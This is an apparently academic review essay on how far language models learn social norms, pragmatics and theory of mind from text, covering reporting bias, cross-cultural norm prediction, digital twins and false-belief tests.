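In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) argued against learning social understanding from static text, their term for news articles, books and encyclopedia entries written for a general audience. Reporting bias was only part of their case. Readers interpret such text using what they already know about people, but a model has to learn that from the text too.

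Static text also doesn't directly show what the writer intended or which words the writer decided against. If someone asks where Taylor lives and hears "Somewhere in the U.S.", she can infer that the speaker either doesn't know or doesn't want to say, since a more exact answer would have been easy to give. In conversation, people find out at once whether a remark has confused or hurt someone, and they can rephrase it. Most passages also follow one main character, so they show less of what everyone else thinks.

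Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3, one of the largest language models of the time. It answered 55% of questions about everyday social situations correctly, more than 30 percentage points below people. It did worse on questions about secondary characters than about the main one. For example, after reading that Aubrey was making extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, it predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a holiday. On stories in which someone moves an object while another person is away, it correctly answered 60% of questions about where people would look for the object, compared with at least 90% of questions about where the object had started or ended up.

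Those scores are now out of date. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost always picked the intended meaning of indirect requests and hints, so it is hard to argue that a model must live among people to learn such things. But Sap and colleagues mainly doubted that larger models and more static text were the most effective way to learn them, and recent scores don't settle that. Post-training ratings also supply some of the feedback that static text lacks.

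The point about intentions also has a mathematical version. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat the speaker's meaning M, the utterance U and the context C as random variables. They measure how uncertain a listener remains about the meaning after hearing only the words, written H(M | U), and split it in two:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

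The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even when the listener knows the context. The second is what the context adds to the words. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the words alone cannot exceed

1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(k − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Suppose that "Don't go to any trouble" fits five meanings equally well, and that anyone who knew the guest and her day could tell which she intended. Then H(M | U) is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and all of it comes from the second term. The formula gives a ceiling of one in five, which is no better than a blind guess, and training on more text cannot raise it.

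The proof holds for any system that receives only the words, including a person who reads the guest's remark on a slip of paper. It is less discouraging for a whole corpus, because Cheng and Cotterell count everything outside the utterance as context, and some of that context may be written down elsewhere. A novelist may mention on the previous page that the guest came straight from work and missed lunch, and a model that reads both pages has that part of the context. The limit applies to whatever nobody wrote down, so how much it matters in practice depends on reporting bias.

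### Who writes, and for whom

Many people contribute little or nothing to the corpus, and the values of those who write most can influence how a model presents everyone else's. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson et al. (2026) asked a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received very little post-training, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. It recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal as a call for immigration control, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique as dating advice. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved more of the original values, perhaps because their drafters had already negotiated wording that many countries could accept. These results describe one old model and are only indirect evidence about who wrote its corpus.

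Text from other languages can supply customs that English speakers never mention, but it won't help with things that nobody mentions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked at four kinds of information that people tend to leave out of image captions: where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after. For example, someone is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that 37 people are standing behind a field. A model whose training data included translated captions from other languages did no better overall on these four kinds of information than one trained on English captions alone.

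Much of life never reaches a public page in any language. People settle arguments in kitchens and apologise by private message, and the physicists who dismissed the fringe paper formed such judgements mostly in conversation. Many ordinary troubles also go unrecorded. *How Many Times Do People Usually Experience Different Kinds of Stressors Each Day?* (Neupane and Almeida, 2025) used data from 68 people who spent 100 days with wearable devices that prompted them to describe stressful events soon after they happened. The devices prompted them about only a small share of events, so the researchers estimated the rest and arrived at 5.39 stressful events a day, including 1.76 about work and 0.55 about transport. Even psychologists' diaries and evening interviews could not have given these figures directly, and few people would post publicly about each late bus.

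When people write for an audience, they choose what to show it. "Won the race" appeared 66,011 times in the web text from 2006 and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Vaguer phrases that carry no stigma, such as "entered the race", appeared only 22,512 times in total. Some of this is due to vanity and some to sports reporters giving readers the result they want, and a learner can't separate the two by counting. Forums where people go to complain overrepresent bad experiences instead, so a model could get a flattering picture of family dinners from one website and a miserable one from another.

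Text written by language models can leave out the same obvious things, because the models learned to write from people. Kamath and colleagues examined the training data of LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text. GPT-4 had written much of that data. About 12% of the entries contained counting words, but by the researchers' estimate only 6% counted something visible in the image, and many of the others were wrong. The data also contained little about time or absence, neither of which was in GPT-4's instructions. As more of the internet comes from language models, later models may inherit these omissions along with new mistakes.

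### What people do write down

Plenty of writing states what people leave unsaid in conversation. A novelist can report that a guest refused the soup only to be polite, which supplies the intention that Sap and colleagues found missing. Advice columns print letters from people who are unsure whether they gave offence, and the replies suggest what they should have said. In a quarrel, people tell each other which remark hurt and why, and diarists may record what they were too embarrassed to say at the time. Some authors write for readers who don't share the usual background. Sap and colleagues mention Social Stories, which help autistic people with social situations, as the sort of text that might teach a model more efficiently, but they warn that such material is scarce and expensive to produce.

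These kinds of writing are also skewed, since people rarely write to an advice column about a pleasant visit. But writers also reveal ordinary facts without meaning to. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" that they normally sleep every day. If someone writes that Sally crashed her car but wasn't hurt, the "but" implies that crashes often hurt people. Similarly, a complaint that a guest took the last slice without asking implies that guests are expected to ask, even if no one in the corpus states the rule.

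To use such clues, a learner has to notice when a writer mentions something *because* it was unexpected. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested when people do this. Participants read a short conversation about a woman, Anahita, who had thanked her boss. If the speaker added "And hey, guess what, she meant it!", participants tended to conclude that Anahita usually didn't mean it. If the speaker said only "She meant it", they tended to think she meant it more often than they would otherwise have guessed. So people rely on emphasis to tell that an ordinary event is unusual for someone, rather than inferring it from every mention. They also drew this conclusion more readily when it reflected badly on the person. In speech, much of that emphasis is in the voice, which a transcript doesn't capture.

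Early language models were bad at this kind of inference. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tried to improve several models' predictions of what would happen next by adding sentences like "but she wasn't hurt", and usually made them worse. One model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions, yet for some reason his eyes did not water. It had connected onions with tears but failed to account for the lack of onions. More text helps with the underlying skill. Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, tested whether small models could detect when a speaker breaks Grice's rules of conversation. Models trained on up to 100 million tokens did better than those trained on up to 10 million, but worse than children or a model trained on 3 trillion.

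### Whether larger models overcome the bias

The first language models that researchers tested for reporting bias often made it worse. Shwartz and Choi found that the models had learned some facts that people seldom state, but exaggerated how often rare events happen even more than the text did. BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia, greatly overestimated how often people die, perhaps because so many Wikipedia articles are about dead people. A version of GPT-2, asked what happened after a man turned on a tap, once continued that his blood "was sprayed everywhere". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found a similar exaggeration when models gave the typical colours of objects.

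Larger models then did much better on colours. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, and an early model ranked green first. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 198 objects that have one typical colour. The colour that books mention most often with each object was right 44% of the time. After seeing five worked examples, the smallest GPT-3 model got 20% right and the largest 82%. The largest models' answers also matched people's judgements more closely than they matched the word counts, so those models had done more than memorise which words occur together.

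Kamath and colleagues found much less benefit from size when they tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an older type of model that matches images with captions. Larger models and more data improved counting somewhat, but hardly helped with absence and did not help with position or time. The captions left out this information because people had not thought to include it. When the researchers gave people ordinary instructions for captioning 100 photographs, people mentioned what was absent in two captions and what came before or after in two. When the researchers explicitly asked for these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Some commercial models from 2024 did far better than OpenCLIP, but their developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size.

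The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because some concepts carry over to new settings more easily than others. Kamath and colleagues note that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. But "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Social knowledge probably includes both kinds of concept. Gratitude may be fairly easy to recognise across settings, while a polite refusal takes different forms depending on whether the offer is coffee, a taxi fare or a second helping.

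Gaps in the corpus are also hard to interpret, because people leave out things that are obvious, very rare, or impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 models that had only been pretrained and found that their predictions did not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones.

The most recent evidence on everyday events is mixed. Chi and colleagues asked people and ten models questions such as how likely someone thanking their boss is to mean it, or to be in tears. They measured each model's agreement with people on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Only GPT-5.4, and only when it reasoned before answering, scored above 0.4 on both the events meant to be typical (0.43) and those meant to be unusual (0.51). Many of the questions were close calls, though. Most raters agreed that the event meant to be typical was likely and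 the one meant to be unusual was unlikely in only 36% of the pairs the researchers generated.

Low agreement also doesn't show that reporting bias is to blame. A model that had only learned the wrong frequencies from its corpus should give the same wrong answer each time, but most models often changed their answers when the researchers asked about the same events again in a short conversation about a named person. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave the same rating more than 80% of the time for both kinds of event.

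## How well do current models predict what people judge and do?

When people disagree about what is typical, it is hard to tell whether a model is wrong. Averaging many people's judgments of the same thing gives researchers a firmer standard. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) did this for everyday manners in the United States in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, and one model they tested came closer to the average than any of the people did.

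Researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and flirting, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9. In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario. They asked five times and averaged its answers.

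GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the participants' mean ratings by 0.68 points on average, less than any individual participant's ratings did. In August the researchers repeated the test with three newer models.

| Model | Average distance from the mean rating | Participants who were further away | The same, after rounding the model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
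| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is included because people could give only whole numbers. GPT-5 was slightly better than GPT-4.5 at telling which scenarios people rated higher (its estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings, against 89%), but its estimates were further off.

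GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72 and the model rated 3.02. The newer models came within 1.2 points of people on that scenario, so the error was probably specific to GPT-4.5. Reading in church was harder for the models to predict. People rated it 6.43, GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it lower still, while GPT-5 rated it too high. Strimling and colleagues think that people pictured reading hymns and scripture, whereas most of the models interpreted the scenario as someone reading alone during the service.

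All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more appropriate than people did, and mumbling there as less appropriate. They may overrate kissing because films and novels often show romance in cinemas but seldom show annoyed neighbours, a form of reporting bias. They may underrate mumbling because it sounds rude in general, although it is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. The researchers call these explanations speculative.

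They also conclude that a model can learn social norms from language alone. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because commercial models also learn from people's ratings in post-training. But it adds to the evidence that a machine can learn unwritten norms without living among people.

### Knowing a norm without sharing it

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while people gave their own views. Someone may know perfectly well that most people don't mind a passenger talking on the phone on a bus, and still give it a low rating because she can't stand it. Suppose that people's ratings X of a scenario follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average distance between a person's rating and the mean is then

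E|X − μ| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

GPT-4.5 could have beaten all 555 participants even if every one of them had known every norm perfectly, because individual ratings vary around the mean. The average ratings had a median standard error of 0.32, with about 40 ratings behind each, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 (0.32 × √40). With that spread, people's ratings are on average 1.6 points from the mean, more than twice GPT-4.5's average error of 0.68. The true figure may be somewhat below 1.6, because the spread is smaller where nearly everyone agrees. But over 50 scenarios a person's lucky and unlucky answers largely even out, so hardly anyone would have an average error as low as 0.68.

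Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed. They argue that when people rate how appropriate something is, they mostly report what they think the shared norm is, so a rating far from the mean is a kind of mistake. This is plausible for fighting at a job interview, but less so for flirting on a bus, where people may understand the norm and disagree with it.

In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), the same group later ran a fairer test by asking 320 people to estimate the average ratings, as the models had to. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the models' advantage was real, although the earlier comparison could not have shown it. Many people gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour had to be either right or wrong, even though the question was about an average.

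People did much better as a group, because they made different mistakes and these largely cancelled out when the researchers averaged their estimates. Averaging several models helped little. If each estimate has an error variance of s², and any two errors have a correlation of c, the average of n estimates has an error variance of

s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

If people's errors are independent, the average of 100 people has a tenth of one person's typical error. In the 2025 study, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of similar models would still leave at least 70% of one model's typical error. Mixtures of people and models did best, because people and models make different errors.

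Models may predict people's average judgments well because their training text already combines the opinions of many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* offers this explanation and treats training as a distilled form of crowdsourcing. The more often people in the training text endorse a statement, the more likely a model is to accept it.

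This can make a model seem to understand individuals. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories, which described things like income, lifespan and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

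A model could agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by predicting what most people prefer. Suppose 70% of people would choose the longer life in one pair of stories and 30% the richer one. Two people picked at random would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while a model that always sided with the majority would agree with a random person 70% of the time. The model would capture something important about what people want from life, but it couldn't identify which people would choose the richer one.

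### The same manners in ninety societies

An American average is probably one of the easiest for these models to estimate, because so many Americans write online. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in 10 situations). *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used that survey to test GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking each model for the average rating in each society on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

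A model can get the differences between societies wrong in two ways. Suppose the average rating for singing on a bus is 1 in one society, 0 in a second and −1 in a third. A model that predicts 0.4, 0 and −0.4 has the right order but makes the societies too similar. One that predicts −1, 0 and 1 has the right amount of variation but reverses the order.

For the typical scenario, the models' estimates varied across societies less than half as much as the survey averages did, with ratios between 0.43 and 0.49. Correcting for noise from the survey's small samples raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey averages was also low, ranging from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

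This wasn't because the models avoided extreme numbers. Within a single society, their ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, and correlated with the survey ratings at 0.83 to 0.87. A model may correctly predict that people find laughing more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, which is probably true in most places, without predicting which societies object most to laughing at a funeral.

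Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents. In the average society, GPT-5.4 came closer to the mean than 46% of respondents did, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82%. The figures for single societies ranged from 2% to 99%. The models did much worse than in the American study, even though they had the same unfair advantage, since these respondents had also given their own views.

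The models were better at predicting where people would object to kissing and flirting than to some other behaviours. GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation with the survey of 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Respondents had also said why someone would disapprove of a behaviour, and the models did best where the reason was vulgarity. This held after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed over each scenario. After finding the pattern in GPT-5, they predicted that it would appear in the other three models, and it did.

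One possible reason is that people write more openly about vulgarity. A travel guide is likely to warn visitors about kissing in the street but is unlikely to mention where people read newspapers. Eriksson and colleagues treat this explanation as provisional because they had only 15 behaviours to compare.

English prompts may also fail to bring out some of what the models have learned, as happened with DeepSeek V3 and Persian manners. To check, the researchers translated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies. This closed between 22% and 69% of the gap in how much the estimates varied, depending on the model. But in a further test with four countries and four languages, the added variation brought the estimates closer to the real differences in only two of the four models. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model could recover the differences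 between the two countries in English or Arabic. The researchers can't say how much of the shortfall is missing knowledge and how much is knowledge that their prompts failed to bring out.

The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. This doesn't seem to explain the low correlations, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its average correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that models in a different study overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others.

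When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they had given for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave ratings closest to those for Australia. These default ratings matched Americans' actual survey answers less closely. Among the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th, depending on the model, in how well its surveyed norms matched the default ratings.

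### How manners have changed

Norms also change, and a corpus contains text from many years. In a supplement to the same paper, Eriksson and colleagues compared their survey, from 2023 and 2024, with one by other researchers from 2000 to 2003. The two surveys shared 120 scenarios and 26 societies. Eriksson's team asked each model for the average rating now and twenty years earlier, and checked whether the difference matched the change between the surveys.

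GPT-5 got the direction of change right for 52% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 for 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65%. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have scored 56%, which only Gemini beat.

Much of the models' success came from scenarios about listening to music on headphones, which became more acceptable as portable players and phones spread. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change was 0.24 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6. Without the ten headphone scenarios, it was about zero for both. Gemini's fell from 0.46 to 0.35, so it had learned something about other changes too. The two surveys questioned different people, which may account for some of the measured change. But there is little sign that the three models other than Gemini learned from two decades of text how manners had changed.

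### Predicting one person

A model that accurately predicts what people want on average may still be wrong about a particular person. To predict individuals, researchers build digital twins, language models given data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. A good twin could answer surveys or negotiate on that person's behalf, and companies already sell digital twins.

The largest public test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from Columbia University. Its participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, background, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers created a "digital twin" of each person by putting those answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would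 share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

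| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 was only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers scored. Adding the hundreds of extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over using the 14 demographic facts alone. It did raise the correlation, but only to about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Other models and settings raised it no higher than 0.23.

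Twins can improve on correlation without improving on accuracy. Suppose two people of similar age and income rate how little control they have over their lives, and one answers 2 and the other 4. Twins given only the demographic facts may answer 3 for both. If twins given the full data answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but their answers show which person feels less in control. On a question like this in one of the 19 studies, the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

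The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave without any information about the person than to the person's own answers. The researchers estimated that the average answer of all the twins was about as reliable as the average of a random sample of ten people.

Some of the errors were systematic. Twins were more likely than the people they modeled to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they made fewer of the usual reasoning mistakes. They also matched people less well on questions where one answer makes a better impression, apparently because they gave that answer more often than people did.

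### Why earlier twins looked better

Two earlier projects had reported much better results. In 2024 Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they retook it. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, a twin that got 68% right would score 85%. The team that collected the Columbia study's 500 answers per person had similarly reported 88% for its own twins, but had not compared them with twins built only from demographic facts.

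A high score of this kind doesn't require much knowledge of the person, because people agree about so much. The interview study also reported a much higher correlation than the Columbia study, but Peng and colleagues point out that the interview study calculated it across one person's answers to different questions, while the Columbia study calculated it across different people's answers to one question.

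To see why this matters, suppose that each answer is the average answer to that question plus the person's own deviation from it. The averages differ between questions with a standard deviation of a, and people deviate from them with a standard deviation of b. A twin that knows the averages and nothing else will give the same answers for everyone. Its correlation with one person's answers across the questions will typically be about

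a / √(a² + b²)

If a is 2 and b is 1, that is 0.89. But on any single question this twin makes the same prediction for everyone, so it can't be used to predict who will answer higher than others. The norm study in 90 societies shows a similar pattern. The models' correlations were above 0.8 across scenarios within one society, but at most 0.33 across societies for one scenario.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for several models. Correlations across a person's answers were consistently higher than correlations across people. On 17 tasks from the data behind the Columbia twins, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. These twins were also more sensible than people. In a scenario that tests whether people would rather do nothing than risk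 causing harm, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on which of five models was used.

Twins predict a person's answers better when the data about that person are relevant to the question. Zhang and Ma found that twins predicted answers to a personality test well when they had the person's answers on related traits, and that adding everything else the researchers knew about the person hardly helped. The low average in the Columbia study may be partly because a personality test reveals little about someone's view of hiring algorithms. It would be fairer to compare the twins with a friend or spouse guessing the same answers, since people don't predict each other perfectly either.

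### Matching the effect but missing the person

Digital twins can also reproduce an experiment's result without capturing anything about the individuals in it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) show this with a thought experiment in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* If a set of twin answers reproduces an experiment perfectly, shuffling them at random among the people who received the same treatment leaves the averages unchanged, but each person's assigned answer no longer contains any information about that individual.

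They then analysed 12 classic experiments on the Columbia twins. In one, people choose differently depending on whether the researchers describe the options as gains or as losses. The difference was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins, so the twins seem to have reproduced the effect. But within each version of the question, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins was 0.003. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028.

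Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could question fewer people and let twins fill the gap. If the correlation between people and twins is ρ, and a study has n people with known answers and N additional twins, then the twins can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

As the number of twins grows, the reduction in variance approaches ρ². At the Columbia study's average correlation of 0.20, even an unlimited number of twins could reduce the variance by only 4%. In the best of the 12 experiments, the correlation was 0.26, which is equivalent to having about 7% more human participants. In that same experiment, the twins' average effect had the wrong sign, so good information about individuals doesn't guarantee a correct average.

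Many of these tasks have no obvious connection to personality or background, so the researchers added one in which a known fact about each person should matter a lot. They used an earlier study in which American Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how much the other party disliked and dehumanised them. Newer models and richer descriptions of respondents improved some aspects of the predictions, but did not reliably reduce the number of people a study would need.

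Training a model directly on human behaviour might work better than describing a person in a prompt. In 2025, Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training Meta's Llama on behavioural data from many people. Wang and colleagues note that this improved predictions for people and experiments outside the training data, which is good evidence that the model learned something general about how people behave in experiments. But a new participant will usually do much the same as earlier ones, so a model can predict newcomers well without capturing how they differ.

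When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build their twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They don't treat this as a refutation, since Centaur's older Llama base model, the format of their prompts or the unfamiliar questions could explain the gap. Still, the result suggests that Centaur's skill at predicting behavior in experiments won't automatically carry over to predicting a particular person.

### Influencing people

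Surveys measure what people think or say they would do, while persuasion experiments test whether a system can change it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result is harder to dismiss than agreement on a questionnaire because it measures what people did.

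A system that persuades people this well must in some sense have learned what moves them, though perhaps only what moves most of them. An appeal that works on the average person will raise more money than a weak one even if everyone hears the same words, just as twins can reproduce an average effect without matching any individual. A system may also succeed because it can draw on more facts than a canvasser or keep answering objections for longer.

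Researchers could separate these explanations by having a system write an appeal for each person, then giving half the people an appeal written for somebody else. If the swapped appeals raised just as much money, knowledge about individuals would have contributed nothing. If they raised much less, the system must have captured something about each person that the twins in these studies mostly did not.

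Even then, the amount of money raised would not show whether people were glad to have given it, because a skilful fundraiser can talk people into giving when they don't want to.

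## How can understanding be told apart from familiarity with the text?

A learner has understood something about people if it can handle cases that its corpus did not contain, respond correctly when a detail changes, and use what it knows when choosing what to do, without a reminder. For example, a host who understands "Don't go to any trouble" can do more than say what guests usually mean by it. She can interpret an excuse she has never heard, such as a guest saying he is saving his appetite for breakfast. If the guest walks in carrying an empty pizza box, she stops assuming that he is hungry. When deciding whether to suggest a long walk, she remembers that he may need supper first, although nobody has asked her about food.

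A high test score doesn't establish that a machine understands. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely at 213 × 261, for a score of 99%. Ullman (2023) argues in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that the failure matters more than the average, because it suggests that the machine memorised a table and never learned to multiply. Its developers could add the missing answer to the table after each new failure, which would raise the score without changing the method. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call this "training away" in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. They recommend testing openly accessible models that stay fixed, because companies can keep changing a commercial model after researchers publish its mistakes.

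### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Psychologists have debated this question mainly about theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. They often test it in children with a false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the child knows is false.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave such stories to language models. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, but she reads the label. The model then completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and another about what she believes is in it while it is still closed. The right answers are popcorn and chocolate. A system that tracked only what was actually in the bag would answer popcorn both times. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022,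 gave the right word a probability of at least 99% in both sentences.

*Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023) reports that in the first round of tests, GPT-3.5 got 85% of the tasks of this type right and GPT-4 nearly 90%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Text is full of characters who believe different things, so a system that can track their beliefs will predict the text better. The computer scientists Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis replied that the models might have memorised answers from articles about these tests. Kosinski had used newly written stories to prevent that, but a newly written story can still follow the same plot as a published one.

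Ullman took two of the stories and made small changes that should have altered the answer. These are his results for Sam's bag.

| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
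| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out, and both men later come back. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark would think the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself. An accidental double space also changed one of the model's answers about the transparent bag, so Ullman had to correct an early version of his paper.

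These mistakes resemble the overshadowing that Collins and Thorne found with the Monty Hall problem, where a familiar plot prompted the familiar answer. Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 had probably not learned anything like theory of mind.

Kosinski then made his test much stricter. He gave each of 40 tasks three control stories in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for Sam's story, she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin she believes tells her what the bag contains. He also wrote a reversed version of all four stories, with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model solved a task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly, which random guessing between the two snacks would achieve once in 65,536 attempts. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies.

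Under this rule, occasional mistakes lower a model's score sharply. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 90% of the sentences right would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the tasks. GPT-3.5 could therefore have scored low while getting most of the sentences right. GPT-4's score is harder to explain by a simple trick such as always repeating the label, since that would fail the controls.

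Other researchers questioned what Ullman's changes had tested. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-bag story step by step to find out where models went wrong. Often the models failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This is a serious gap in reasoning about what people can see, but a model with it might still reason well about beliefs. Hu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people did worse on the altered stories too, although the models did even worse.

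Models can also pass tests for the wrong reasons. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. Something similar seems to have happened in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which compared models with 1,907 people. Meta's LLaMA2 beat people at recognising faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that it may simply have tended to answer that speakers didn't know things. GPT-4 did badly at the same task, apparently because it avoided committing to an answer, not because it failed to make the inference.

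In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for tests with "radically different patterns", not just new characters and objects. The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is now in the past, but their request applies to any later model.

### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote stories that are easier to follow than most false-belief tasks but leave more unsaid. In a typical two-sentence story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so a reader has to realise that nobody can see into a closed can.

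The researchers asked the models three questions about each story: whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after revealing that she paid, whether that was reasonable. They used language models to draft 3,600 stories about shops, offices, second-hand sales and similar settings, and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all judged valid. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%.

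| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
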